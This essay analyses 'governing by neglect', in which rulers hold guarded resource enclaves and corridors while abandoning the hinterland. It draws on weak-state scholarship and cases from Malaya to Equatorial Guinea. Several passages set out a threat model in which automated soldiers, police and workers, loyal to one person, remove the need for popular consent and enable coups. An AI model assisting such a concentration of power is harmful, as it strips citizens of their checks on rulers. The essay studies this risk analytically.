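# Governing by Neglect: Rulers Who Guard a Few Sites and Abandon the Rest

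## The argument that a ruler need not govern everything

A government that governs by neglect deliberately leaves people and territory without administration, services or regular policing, while keeping the power to stop anyone there from challenging it. Some oil states and warlord rulers have come close to this with human guards. More speculatively, a ruler whose soldiers, police and workers were mostly machines might be able to hold the mines, power plants, factories, ports and data centres that matter and neglect the rest of the country.

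The idea of a regime that guards a few sites and abandons the rest is a hypothesis about the future, and no such regime exists. It combines studies of weak states (James Ferguson's work on guarded mineral sites in Africa, William Reno's on warlord rule) with recent writing on AI and political power.

An imagined country has 40 million people and covers about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. It has twenty sites worth holding: six mines, three oil and gas fields, four power plants, two ports, two factory districts, a refinery, an airport and a campus of data centres. These sites are enclaves, places that give the ruler income or power and are cut off from the surrounding land by fences and guards. The roads, pipelines, power lines and cables between them are corridors, which run for 1,500 kilometres in total. Everything else is hinterland, which the ruler claims but does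 not govern. If an average site takes up 25 square kilometres and the ruler guards a strip one kilometre wide along every corridor, the guarded land comes to about 2,000 square kilometres, or 0.4 per cent of the country. Nearly all of the 40 million people live on the rest.

### What a state ordinarily does

Most governments do much more than guard sites. They defend borders, police towns and roads, collect taxes, run courts, and pay for services such as schools, clinics and water. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) listed the four state activities that have probably been most persistent across history: keeping internal order, fighting foreign enemies, maintaining communications (in which he included coinage and weights and measures as well as roads), and redistributing resources between regions, classes and age groups.

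These tasks benefit different groups. Order mostly protects people who own property, trading groups gain most from roads and a common currency, and redistribution keeps alive people who cannot work. Mann thought rulers get their freedom of action because many groups need these tasks done and a central staff does them most efficiently, which makes the staff indispensable and lets it play the groups off against one another. The ruler of the imagined country gives up that advantage in the hinterland. A town 200 km from the nearest mine has no judge, no paid teacher and no tax collector, so the ruler has little to offer or withhold there except force.

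Mann is better known for distinguishing two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann uses the example of the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish, but only if the victim is at hand. People out of her sight were fairly safe. A modern tax office cannot order executions, but it can assess almost anyone's income at source, anywhere in the country. Because the two kinds of power vary independently, Mann combined them to get four types of state.

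| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, ancient Egypt) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately) |

The imagined country is closest to Mann's imperial type, but it does not fit neatly into any one type. Its ruler has high despotic power everywhere. Infrastructural power is very high inside the enclaves, where cameras and machines reach every gate and pipe, and almost nonexistent outside them. Mann's imperial states relied on other power groups, such as local notables, to reach the population, whereas a neglectful ruler might not try to reach it.

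A less famous passage in the same essay comes closer to the hypothesis. Mann observed that armed force has two ranges. Controlling people's everyday behaviour by force takes so many troops and supplies that it works only near the army, in areas with a surplus to live on, so it stays "in pockets and along communications routes". Over a much larger area, force can only set broad limits. People there hand over tribute, or at least refrain from rebelling, because they expect a punitive expedition if they don't. This is nearly the same as the modern pattern of enclaves, corridors and hinterland. Mann was describing a limit on what soldiers can do for a government, and he used it to argue that a state is more than its army. A ruler who governs by neglect would deliberately accept that limit and stop trying to govern beyond it.

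### Why rulers have needed people

The usual explanation for why more rulers have not governed this way is that they needed the population for money, work and fighting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence without a sudden takeover, makes this argument using Charles Tilly's point that governments which depended on citizens' labour, taxes and military service had reason to educate them and widen their political rights. It also cites Margaret Levi's observation that even ordinary tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance, since no government can coerce everyone all the time.

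A government that lives on taxes gains when its people are healthy, skilled and working. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar assets, depend less on their people, so they can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the elites and officers whose support they need. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will have a similar effect on other countries. If machines produce most of the output, most of the revenue comes from machines and their owners, and a government has less reason to invest in human skill.

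The transition could be painful for existing tax states, however. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its benchmark calibration, automation raises value added by 12 per cent but shifts income towards capital. Automating the public sector saves money, yet in the benchmark it still worsens the public finances of the EU as a whole and of all but two member states, because the loss of tax base is larger than the saving. Growth alone does not close the gap. Governments would probably have to shrink public services as a share of the economy, collect a larger share of value added in tax, or charge fees. The model covers states that intend to keep serving their populations. A ruler without that intention could cut services far below anything in the paper, which would largely remove the fiscal pressure. Such a ruler would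 still lose revenue if foreigners owned all the new capital, because the paper finds that income going abroad escapes much of the tax system. The ruler of the imagined country therefore has to own the twenty sites, or at least control who gets paid from them.

Labour gave people a second source of leverage over their rulers. Rulers needed people to dig ore, load ships and keep accounts, and a strike at a port or refinery could hurt a government within days. Officials could also delay or soften orders they disliked. Machines that did this work would remove both kinds of leverage, at least where they did all of it. The cost of automating physical work is still very uncertain. A rough estimate by Benjamin Todd, which the research organisation Forethought cites, is that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, possibly falling to under $1 if manufacturers scale up production. Robots that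 match people at all physical tasks do not exist yet.

The need for soldiers is more complicated, because it combines numbers with obedience.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage provide some long-run evidence on army size in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, they argue, an army of millions would have starved because it had to live off the land it crossed. Trains could feed such an army and the telegraph could direct it, so states could put up to a tenth of their people in uniform. Missiles and precision weapons later made that less useful. They use regressions to compare armies before and after certain dates, and find a jump in size from 1859, when railways first mattered in a war, and a fall from 1970, around the arrival of cruise missiles. They find no significant change from 1789, which counts against the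 popular view that the French Revolution created the mass army. When they added the length of each country's railways, the 1859 effect shrank and lost statistical significance, and the 1970 effect did the same once they added possession of cruise missiles. They do not claim to have established the mechanism.

If they are right, rulers' need for millions of soldiers lasted a little over a century and had faded before anyone built a capable AI system. That matters for politics because other work by Scheve and Stasavage links mass mobilisation to steeply progressive taxes, which the wealthy paid in return for other people's service. But the study covers armies that great powers kept largely for use against each other, so it offers little evidence about how many people a ruler needs to control a population or guard a pipeline at home.

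Obedience is the older problem, and more guns do not solve it. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, pointed out that governments have always had an overwhelming advantage in weapons over their own citizens, and that revolutions succeeded anyway. The advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956 the weapons changed hands within hours. She concluded that no government has ever rested on violence alone: even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers, and slaveholders, whom their slaves always outnumbered, relied on solidarity among masters. She allowed one possible exception, "the development of robot soldiers", which could let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. (Arendt kept the word "power" for people acting together, and called the use of implements "violence". In her vocabulary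 the neglectful ruler would have violence in the hinterland and no power there at all.)

The idea in that 1969 aside is now a research topic. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce, and that advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. The paper is mainly about how somebody might seize a state, but it adds that a ruler who had done so could then replace even the allies who helped with the coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes a dictator who, with an automated army and police, no longer needs a coalition of supporters to put down uprisings. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two checks that would weaken if those forces were automated. A government with human forces can't do too much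 harm to the people it recruits from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order.

The argument depends on Forethought's assumption that AI will surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and will be able to run robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the day, but said many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five to ten years.

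### The five premises

Put together, the case for governing by neglect comes to five claims.

1. A ruler can live off a few sites. The income from the twenty sites has to cover the machines that guard them, their repair and replacement, and whatever the ruler pays to relatives, allies and foreign friends. Only income that the ruler actually captures counts here, so a rich mine whose profits go overseas adds little.

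2. Governing the remaining regions brings little. This is a claim about the margin: schools, courts and police in the hinterland would cost the ruler more than the extra taxes, workers and recruits were worth. Plenty of economic life could go on out there. It has to be of little use to the ruler, which is also what Drago and Laine predict in their account of the "intelligence curse", the tendency of powerful actors to stop investing in people once AI brings in their income.

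3. Machines can hold the sites without the population's consent. Automated force means weapons, sensors and patrol machines that guard or attack with few human operators. The claim has to cover the 1,500 km of corridors as well as the fences, and it excludes a quiet dependence on local people as guards, drivers or informers. It does allow for some technicians and commanders, any of whom could still refuse an order or sell the ruler out.

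4. The sites can supply themselves or trade for what they lack. Food, water and fuel are part of this, and so are spare parts, chips and new machines to replace worn ones. If the ruler buys these abroad, somebody has to be willing to sell, and at least one port has to stay open.

5. The ruler can keep threats from the hinterland below the level that would topple the regime. Peace is not required. People may steal cable, raid convoys or set up governments of their own, so long as none of them can take and keep the sites. The claim also has to hold over time. Mann noticed that rulers rarely keep techniques of power to themselves: writing began as a tool of Mesopotamian temple and state storehouses, and by about 1000 BC traders and village priests were using simpler scripts to build up rival centres of influence. Drones could spread in the same way.

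Four of these claims are about whether a ruler could survive without governing the hinterland. The claim that governing brings in little money explains why a ruler would choose not to. If governing were profitable, a ruler could still abandon the hinterland, but would give up income, and a rival who governed the same land would end up richer.

Even if all five premises hold, it doesn't follow that any ruler would choose this. People govern places for reasons other than profit, including nationalism, religion, vanity and concern for those who live there. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that a ruler *need not* govern everything.

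The claims also affect one another. A regime that trades for most of what it lacks has longer corridors to protect, and one that spends heavily on guards needs more from its mines. Cheap automation is the awkward case, because machines that made it easy to abandon a region might also make it cheap to run one. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to lower the cost of administration and make surveillance far more pervasive. Its bleakest scenario is a new kind of totalitarian state, which in Mann's terms has enormous infrastructural power. Forethought also expects cheap AI labour to let heads of state enforce more laws and watch more people. The hypothesis of neglect takes from both works the idea that a ruler could do without people's cooperation, but differs from them on what the ruler would do next.

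## What counts as governing by neglect

A ruler governs a region by neglect when the ruler claims it, chooses to leave it without administration, services or regular policing, and can still prevent a serious challenge from it. Leaving the region ungoverned counts as a choice if the ruler had the means to govern it.

All four conditions come in degrees, so a town with a school but no court is partly neglected. The condition about choice is the hardest to check, because an empty police post looks the same whether the government couldn't staff it or chose not to. Several other situations can also look like neglect.

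| Situation | What happens | Why it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The government wants to run the region but lacks the officials, money or roads | The ruler did not choose it |
| Retreat under attack | Rebels or invaders drive the government out | The ruler did not choose it and has usually lost control too |
| Indirect rule | A chief, landlord or militia runs the region with the ruler's consent | Somebody governs on the ruler's behalf |
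| Predation | Agents of the ruler keep coming to take crops, labour or money and give little back | The ruler wants something from the residents, and regular taking requires collectors and quotas |
| Clearing | The ruler removes or kills the residents, as happened on Sudan's oil land | The ruler wants the land empty |

Defeat turns into neglect when a government retreats under attack, recovers and then doesn't bother to go back. A ruler can still be governing by neglect if soldiers occasionally loot, as long as the ruler doesn't depend on the loot.

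### Do rulers always want to govern?

The definition assumes that a ruler might be able to govern a region but not want to. The political scientist and anthropologist Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, thought this was rare. He wrote that governments want legibility, which officials create by settling people in one place and sorting them into standard categories so that the state can count, tax and conscript them. His book is mainly about hill peoples in Southeast Asia who organised their lives to keep the state away, and he saw colonial, communist and neoliberal governments all trying to bring them under state control. He suggested that such projects were "hard-wired" into the modern state.

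Scott based this on what rulers live on. In his account, the ideal territory guarantees a ruler a supply of food, labour, soldiers, tribute and trade goods. He allowed that some states lived off choke points and strategic commodities, which could partly make up for a shortage of grain and people nearby. But these toll states often lacked the men to hold the site that made them rich, and farming states generally beat them in a direct contest. The toll state is a fairly close precedent for the enclave. Its weakness was a shortage of manpower, which automated force would ease, so even on Scott's view a ruler with enough machines might lose interest in the hills.

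In *Standoffish States*, Slater and Kim (2015) think many rulers never had much interest in administering their whole population. They define a standoffish state as one that intentionally avoids detailed knowledge, routine administration and cultural assimilation of a considerable part of its population. They agree with Scott that governments are hostile to people outside their control, but disagree that this hostility usually leads governments to administer them. In their view, rulers care most about minimising political challenges and less about extracting wealth, so they will leave people alone if administering them would be costly or provoke them. They also point out that governments can raise money from people they know little about, as colonial governments in Southeast Asia often did by earning large revenues from opium.

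This does not make standoffish rule kind. People whom a state registers and standardises often get some benefits of citizenship along with the tax bill, whereas Slater and Kim think people at the margins more commonly get brutality and neglect with nothing to offset them. They list four practices by which rulers prevent challenges without administering anyone:

- **Indirect rule:** the centre relies on local strongmen to keep the peace.
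- **Divide and conquer:** the centre sharpens conflicts between groups, so that they don't combine against it.
- **Militarised pacification:** the army terrorises and destroys the strongest challengers, and no administration follows it in.
- **Forcible expulsion:** the government drives out the groups it finds most troublesome.

Their concept of standoffishness is a bit wider than neglect. A government that ran clinics for a minority but never tried to assimilate it would be somewhat standoffish but not neglectful.

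### Malaya, the Philippines and Burma

Slater and Kim test their claim on three insurgencies after the Second World War. Governments have the most reason to register and supervise people when rebels are hiding among them, so if governments stay standoffish even then, the habit must be common.

In British Malaya, a communist uprising began in 1948 among ethnic Chinese squatters on the jungle fringe. Officials had hardly administered these settlements, a failure one historian blamed on "tidakapathy", from the Malay for "never mind". For almost two years the British relied on force. A 1949 government report concluded that effective administration, including police stations, schools and health facilities, was indispensable, but the government did very little to provide it. After mass deportation proved impractical, the authorities began in 1950 to move squatters into "New Villages", which were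 effectively prison camps. The villages received little administration before 1952. The assassination of Henry Gurney, the top British official in Malaya, finally persuaded the government to expand its administration enormously.

Burma never made that change. At independence in 1948, soldiers from the Karen, a large minority, held senior posts in the army. The army purged Karen units that May, many Karen soldiers defected, and by March 1949 Karen forces had captured Mandalay. Because of the purge, soldiers the state had known well became rebels it knew much less about. The army grew during the 1950s while the civil service fell behind. From the 1960s the army's "Four Cuts" campaign tried to deprive insurgents of food, funds, intelligence and recruits, largely by emptying the areas where they lived. Slater and Kim cite a conservative estimate that 500,000 frontier inhabitants died over four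 decades of counterinsurgency.

The Philippines came somewhere in between. The government first left the Huk peasant rebellion to landlords' private guards and the local police, and sent the police 5,000 machine guns. In 1950, when the rebels seemed close to taking power, the defence minister Ramon Magsaysay merged the 22,000-man constabulary into the army and disbanded the private guards. Once the rebellion was under control, the government went back to leaving the countryside to its landlords.

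Slater and Kim attribute the difference between Malaya and Burma to the kind of revolt each faced. A leftist rebellion near the cities, among people the elite regards as foreign, frightens enough powerful groups that they will support paying for administration. A separatist revolt in a distant borderland doesn't frighten enough of them, and officials there lack the interest and the local allies to do more than fight.

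The test can mistake inability for neglect. Rebels make administration more valuable to a government but also far harder, because they can kill the clerks and teachers, so a government that sends only soldiers may be doing all it can. Three countries in one region also can't establish how common standoffishness is, and Slater and Kim say that will take considerable further research. Still, the delay in Malaya is hard to blame on ignorance, since officials had the recommendation in 1949.

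### Which of the four practices are neglect

Strictly speaking, none of the four counts as governing by neglect. They are all ways of preventing challenges, which is only one part of the definition, and a ruler can combine them with a little administration or a lot.

Indirect rule is the closest concept to governing by neglect. A central government delegates its work when it relies on a landlord who collects rent, settles disputes and answers to it. It governs by neglect when it asks him only to keep the district quiet and takes no interest in what happens to the people there, even though they still live under his rule. The Philippine countryside before 1950 was closer to neglect than to delegation. Divide and conquer is less similar to neglect because it can accompany dense administration, as it did in Malaya. Even the hearts-and-minds campaign there depended on the Malay majority's refusal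 to accept a bid for power by a Chinese minority.

A neglectful ruler would enforce the arrangement through militarised pacification, at least in the form of occasional expeditions. If the expeditions never stop, the region is at war rather than left alone. Forcible expulsion isn't neglect either, because it is a form of clearing. So Burma, which Slater and Kim call a paradigmatic case of pacification and expulsion, is a poor example of neglect, though it shows what neglect could turn into if the hinterland fought back.

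### Useful and useless territory

French colonial rule divided land in a way that sounds like the hypothesis. "Maroc utile", or useful Morocco, ran roughly from Fez and Meknès in the north to Mogador on the coast, and the unsubdued tribes lived beyond it, according to Chemins de mémoire's *La manifestation d’une rupture ?*, a history on a French government site. Baudoui and Mouline (2004), in *Lyautey et l’aménagement des villes marocaines*, use the phrase for the area where the protectorate built its modern towns. (The label has since travelled, as in "useful Syria".)

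Morocco doesn't fit the definition, though, because France intended to hold the areas it did not yet control. In 1924 the staff of Hubert Lyautey, who ran the protectorate, estimated that between a quarter and a third of the sultanate still had to be pacified, and the fighting in the south went on into the mid-1930s.

Chad fits much better. Country Studies' *French and Colonial Administration*, a Library of Congress history, describes France governing only the south of the colony effectively. In the huge desert prefecture of Borkou-Ennedi-Tibesti, a handful of French officers tacitly agreed with the inhabitants that the army would usually leave them alone if the caravan trails stayed reasonably safe and people kept a minimum of order. This is almost exactly an arrangement of corridors and hinterland. Slave raids continued elsewhere in the colony in the 1920s, and a 1923 report described raiders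 seizing Senegalese pilgrims on their way to Mecca and selling them.

Whether France chose to neglect Chad depends on which level of the French government is meant. Country Studies says that within Chad there was neither the will nor the resources to do much more than keep up a semblance of order. Colonial officials resisted postings there, and 42 per cent of the colony's subdivisions had no official administrator in 1928. The lieutenant governor in Fort-Lamy probably could not have filled those posts, but Paris probably could have, and it ranked Chad near the bottom of its priorities.

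The useful part, the cotton south, had more roads, schools and income than the desert, but its working administration was also predatory. It relocated villages and forced people to work as porters, which killed thousands of them. It also imposed compulsory quotas for cotton, and France bought the crop at artificially low prices.

### Colombia and the votes of the periphery

A government can also benefit from leaving armed groups in place. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) argues that national politicians in Colombia gained from right-wing paramilitaries who could deliver votes.

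They begin with a model of a governing party that faces an election and must decide which regions to take back from paramilitaries. It removes them from region *j* when

γ_j + φ(θ_j − m_j)(R/N) > 0.

Here γ_j is the direct gain from retaking the region, in taxes and security, minus the cost of doing it. θ_j is the party's advantage there if people vote freely, and m_j is its advantage if the paramilitaries control the vote. R is the value of holding office, N is the number of regions, and φ measures how much additional votes raise the chance of winning. As an invented example, suppose retaking a region is worth 2, φR/N is 20, and the party would trail by 0.1 in a free vote but leads by 0.2 under paramilitary control. The sum is 2 + 20 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −4, so the party leaves the paramilitaries in place, even though the taxes and security gained from retaking the region would exceed the cost.

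The data cover Colombian municipalities and elections from 1991 to 2006. Acemoglu and colleagues measured paramilitary presence by attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in 1997–2001, and counted the top quarter of municipalities as high-presence. In 2001 the main paramilitary federation, the AUC, decided to enter national politics. In the 2002 senate election, new "third parties", many of them linked to the paramilitaries, gained about 17 percentage points more in high-presence municipalities than elsewhere, or about 12 points more after controls for geography, poverty and earlier political leanings. There was no robust gap before 2002, and guerrilla presence had no consistent effect. Senate lists that drew more of their votes from paramilitary areas later had more members arrested for paramilitary links. By May 2009, 39 legislators were under investigation, 36 had been arrested and 11 had been found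 guilty. Together they made up almost a third of the legislature.

Evidence that the state then spared useful paramilitaries is weaker. Among 319 municipalities with paramilitaries before the 2002 presidential election, paramilitary attacks in 2003–2005 were higher where the winner, Álvaro Uribe, had done well, but the difference was only marginally significant. A more telling result is that paramilitaries persisted more where Uribe did well even though the previous conservative candidate had done badly, which is where paramilitary help was most useful according to the model. This result was significant at the 5 per cent level in the simplest regression but less precise with some sets of controls. The pattern was absent in a comparison using years before the AUC entered politics.

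Acemoglu and colleagues treat these as correlations. They say there is no direct evidence that Uribe had a formal coalition with the paramilitaries, and note that he extradited 14 of their leaders. The number of attacks is also an imperfect measure of control, since an armed group that nobody contests may not need to attack anyone, but a measure based on displaced people gave similar results.

Colombia's arrangement with its paramilitaries was closer to indirect rule by tacit understanding than to neglect. One AUC leader, Salvatore Mancuso, said that his side collected the taxes and delivered justice in its areas. The arrangement also depended on elections. In the model, a government that needed no votes would retake every region where γ_j is above zero, so an autocrat would lack Colombia's reason for leaving militias alone. Autocrats do need some support, though, and Acemoglu and colleagues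 point out that General Musharraf raised the number of seats for Pakistan's tribal areas from eight to twelve. They also argue that a government has more reason to destroy armed groups with national ambitions, and that this helps explain why the paramilitaries were likelier partners than the FARC guerrillas. This suggests that a neglectful ruler might tolerate militias in the hinterland as long as they stayed local.

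### A poor district near the ministries

Distance can't be the whole explanation for absent government. Slater and Kim suspect that people in crowded neighbourhoods within walking distance of government offices in Jakarta, Cairo and Washington, DC, would say they know the state mainly through coercion and neglect, with police who come slowly after a violent crime and leave quickly. They give no figures for this.

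The example only partly fits the definition. A resident of such a district in Washington can still attend a public school, sue a landlord and vote. Policing is the service most clearly missing, and it is very unlikely to be missing because the government can't locate the street. Official absence can also benefit people, as when the police choose to leave a street vendor alone. Slater and Kim cite work by Alisha Holland on Chile and Colombia, where elected politicians deliberately chose not to enforce certain laws against the urban poor.

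### Telling unwillingness from inability

Comparing places, as with the poor district, helps distinguish unwillingness from inability. A government that polices one neighbourhood well and ignores the next has the ability. Changes over time are probably better evidence. The Philippine government found the means to reach the countryside when the Huks threatened it and withdrew when they no longer did, which suggests it was unwilling to govern there. Spending is another sign, as when Burma's government built up an army while its civil service stagnated.

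Governments that are unwilling to govern a region also become unable to over time. A government that never trains officials for a region will have none to send after twenty years. Burma eventually struggled to collect revenue at all. Any claim about whether a ruler "could" govern a place therefore needs a date.

The difference matters because better tools would affect the two kinds of ruler differently. Let B be a ruler's yearly gain from governing a region, C the cost of governing it, and D the cost of containing threats from it if the ruler doesn't govern it. If governing ends the threats, governing is the better choice when B + D exceeds C.

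In an invented example, a region has a B of $10 million and a D of $25 million, and a ruler governs it only if B + D exceeds C. A ruler without trained officials faces a C of $100 million and stays out. If machines cut C to $20 million and D to $15 million, that ruler moves in, because B + D is now $25 million. A capable ruler whose C is $30 million already governs the region, mostly to prevent trouble, because B + D is $35 million. If machines cut C to $20 million and D to $5 million, this ruler leaves, because B + D falls to $15 million.

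With better technology, rulers could start governing places they had neglected only because officials were scarce, and might stop governing places where they had kept a presence only because the residents were dangerous. Scott would expect a well-equipped ruler to go on governing wherever there was something worth taking. Slater and Kim would expect the ruler to govern wherever people could still cause serious trouble. On their account, drones that made rebellion hopeless would remove the kind of pressure that eventually brought administration to Malaya's New Villages.

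## Rulers who lived off guarded sites

Several rulers have lived mostly off a few guarded sites, with a lot of foreign help, while much of the country around them went without government.

### Angola's offshore oil

Foreign investment in Africa has mostly gone into oil and minerals at scattered sites. The anthropologist James Ferguson made this argument in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), disputing a remark in one of Scott's earlier books that global capitalism now standardises the world much as ambitious governments once tried to. Ferguson thought nothing of the kind was happening in Africa. A mine or an oil field there usually had close ties to a head office abroad but hardly any to the nearest town, and a wall and razor wire often separated the two.

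He took Angola as his clearest case. The government lets foreign companies drill offshore. They ship in nearly all their equipment, fly in skilled crews on short contracts and hire very few Angolans. The oil and most of the money never come ashore. In the early 2000s the government received about $5 billion a year from around a million barrels a day.

A strip of Congolese territory separates the province of Cabinda from the rest of Angola. The foreign workers there lived in a gated compound called Malongo. Land mines from the civil war of 1975–2002 still lay around it. Helicopters carried the workers between the compound and the airport, so they never had to pass through the town.

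After about 25 years of booming oil production, Angola ranked 161st out of 173 countries on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Few Angolans could make the government do better. Teachers and farmers could have stopped work for a year without reducing oil output, and the people who could have halted it were foreigners on short contracts.

Angola is a better example of living on rent than of governing by neglect. The rebel movement UNITA held large parts of the interior during the war, so the government couldn't have run schools there. The government also spent 27 years fighting over that land, so it clearly cared who controlled it.

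Oil on land is harder to separate from people than offshore oil, because some people live on top of it. In Sudan, paramilitaries drove residents off oil land, and advertisements for the concessions then described the land as "uninhabited". Ferguson, citing a report by the charity Christian Aid, called this an extreme version of a common manoeuvre. Offshore fields may suit the enclave model so well partly because they have no residents for a ruler to remove.

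Disorder didn't seem to put investors off. An OECD study found that the five African countries that received the most foreign investment in 1994–96, headed by Angola, Zaire and Equatorial Guinea, were all in its "most risky" category. This suggests that a ruler with a rich enough deposit could neglect the rest of the country without losing investors. It doesn't show that bad government attracts investment, because companies go where the oil is, and oil may itself make governments worse.

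In Ferguson's account, aid organisations often provide basic services in the hinterland, especially in areas of crisis. He also noted that the model is old. King Leopold's Congo and the British South Africa Company both relied on private armies to secure extraction where no modern state existed. Unlike Angola, though, Leopold's Congo was closer to predation than to neglect, because its agents needed huge numbers of Africans to collect rubber and forced them to do it.

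### Why the Copperbelt got towns

Mining can work very differently when it needs many workers, as it did on the Zambian Copperbelt. In the late colonial period the copper companies built towns for about 100,000 workers. They provided housing, schools and hospitals, and later social workers, cinemas, sports clubs and classes for miners' wives. The mining was exploitative, as Ferguson says, but the workers became skilled, well paid and unionised, and in time politically powerful.

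After Zambia's independence in 1964, the government depended on voters in the towns and couldn't ignore the Mineworkers' Union. Urban wages rose sharply. The state took 51 per cent of the copper industry in 1969, and educated Zambians moved into management. When the industry declined in the mid-1970s, advocates of privatisation blamed the high wages, social services and strong unions. Later investors mostly avoided such commitments.

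Colonial paternalism and President Kaunda's mildly socialist politics also played a part, but it's hard to imagine the companies building cinemas for workers they didn't need. Ferguson observed that mining was already becoming more like oil extraction, because new technology needed fewer local people and mines were more isolated. The owner of a mine run entirely by machines would have no reason to build a town.

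### The work of keeping an enclave separate

The anthropologist Hannah Appel (2012), in *Walls and white elephants*, found that keeping an enclave sealed off takes constant work. She spent 14 months in Equatorial Guinea, a country of about 600,000 people where American oil and gas companies had invested more than $50 billion since 2000. Oil and gas brought in 98 per cent of government revenue in 2008.

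In the capital, Malabo, people had sporadic electricity and no drinkable running water at home. The Ministry of Finance, next door to Appel, lost power for days or even weeks at a time. The largest oil compound, on the edge of the city, generated enough electricity to supply the whole country. Companies shipped in food from Europe and the United States, ran their own water and sewage systems, and had telephones with Houston area codes. They had almost eliminated malaria inside the walls.

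Appel uses Mann's term "infrastructural power" for what the companies have inside the compounds, where the state does little more than rent them the land. President Obiang, who had ruled since 1979, got the money without running the sites.

The manager who built one compound on the mainland described a year of trouble in which the generators failed, the incinerator wouldn't work, the water wasn't drinkable, and Saharan dust clogged the air conditioning that engineers in Houston had designed. About 800 temporary local workers helped to build it. The finished camp still needed the port, the airport and the roads, though the manager described it as completely self-contained. The compounds also relied on Equatoguinean maids, gardeners, secretaries and security guards, who came in by bus each morning and left at night.

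The separation also depended on favours from the ruler, although companies presented the compounds as places that followed proper procedure in a corrupt country. One oil company's country manager told Appel that its rig cost $700,000 a day to rent, so customs delays were very expensive. When officials held up equipment at the port, he resolved the problem with a few phone calls to people he knew in the ministry.

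Obiang's government didn't ignore the rest of the country completely. In 2004 a US congressional investigation reported that he had stolen oil money through a bank in Washington. The government answered with 19 pages of explanation and 66 pages of charts and photographs of the infrastructure it had built. Ministers also pressed the oil companies to provide schools and hospitals. Obiang depended on foreign companies and banks, and he apparently still felt some need to appear to be governing.

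People outside an enclave can also put pressure on it. In October 2014 protesters gathered outside a guarded oil camp in Turkana, a dry and very poor county in northern Kenya where a company had struck oil in 2012. They wanted jobs and a wider share of the benefits. Enns and Bersaglio (2015), in *Enclave oil development and the rearticulation of citizenship in Turkana, Kenya*, noticed that the protesters addressed the oil companies and not the government. Colonial and independent governments had done little in Turkana, partly because the Turkana resisted being governed, and people had come to rely on aid agencies for food and clinics.

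The companies filled some of the gap. They paid for water tanks, schools and food relief, mainly because they needed local consent to work on the land. One spent about $200,000 on a water project for a lakeside village that had long asked the state for one. Villages far from the drilling got nothing similar, and women had little say in the meetings where companies and elders made the deals. Enns and Bersaglio held interviews and focus groups with 134 people chosen for their knowledge of the oil industry, so the study can't show how common these views were.

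The companies hired guards from the Kenya Police Reserve, whose members are local civilians armed by the government. Reservists who guarded oil camps had less time to protect villages from cattle raiders. The companies therefore depended on local people for both security and access to land. Machines could take over the guarding. If a company could also hold the land by force, and its government allowed it to, it wouldn't need to pay for a water project to gain access.

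### Why a ruler might cripple the state

Oil explains how a ruler can manage without most citizens, but not why a ruler would actively damage the government. The political scientist William Reno (2017) argues in *Fictional States & Atomized Public Spheres* that rulers often do this because they fear their subordinates.

An army strong enough to defeat rebels is also strong enough to remove the president. Between 1956 and 2001 coups succeeded in 30 of the 48 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. In *Armed Rebellion in Collapsed States*, Reno (2002) estimated that African rulers since 1960 had about a 60 per cent chance of their terms ending in violent death, exile or prison. Somalia's president had been building up a national army until 1978, when a coup attempt after a lost war nearly toppled him. After that he relied on networks of clients and made them compete for his favour.

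The same fear applies to civilians. A health minister whose clinics work well has staff in every district, a budget, and a grateful public that may start to ask why the president can't do as well. A ruler who weakens her ministry loses the clinics but also removes a rival. In the chapter *The Distinctive Political Logic of Weak States* (1998), Reno argues that such rulers drop teachers and health workers, among others, because they cost money and do little to keep rivals in check. Foreign lenders who demanded spending cuts made this easier to justify.

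Rulers who have given up on ministries need another way to control people, and many sell access to markets. A loyal associate gets permission to smuggle, and anyone who falls out of favour faces prosecution for the corruption that everyone practises. In Benin in the 1980s, about 90 per cent of trade didn't appear in official statistics, and much of it went through channels that the president and his circle controlled.

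Foreigners are useful to these rulers because they can't easily take power. In the *Introduction* to the same 1998 book, Reno explains that anxious rulers gave mines and other businesses to outsiders partly to keep the income away from local rivals. The rulers spent their share on loyalty and weapons, which helped them gain more income. As the state collapsed, outsiders also took on jobs such as guarding the ruler and dealing with other governments.

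Reno stresses that warlord governments are very bad at providing security and services but very good at interfering in people's lives. They turn private quarrels over land or market stalls into political fights, arm one side, then switch to the other. This is divide and conquer within villages, and it spreads guns among people who may later use them against the ruler. A ruler with automated force might not need this tactic.

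Most of Reno's examples are countries that collapsed, so we can't use them to judge how often the same methods keep a ruler safe. He does mention Gabon and Togo, where sons succeeded presidents who had ruled for life. It's also often hard to tell whether a ruler neglected territory as a strategy or because the state was bankrupt.

### Mobutu's Zaire

Joseph-Désiré Mobutu took power in the Congo in a coup in 1965, after several years of rebellion, and later renamed the country Zaire. His early record looked good to outsiders. One scholar wrote in 1972 that the country seemed to have entered a period of unprecedented prosperity after a 1967 plan to stabilise the currency.

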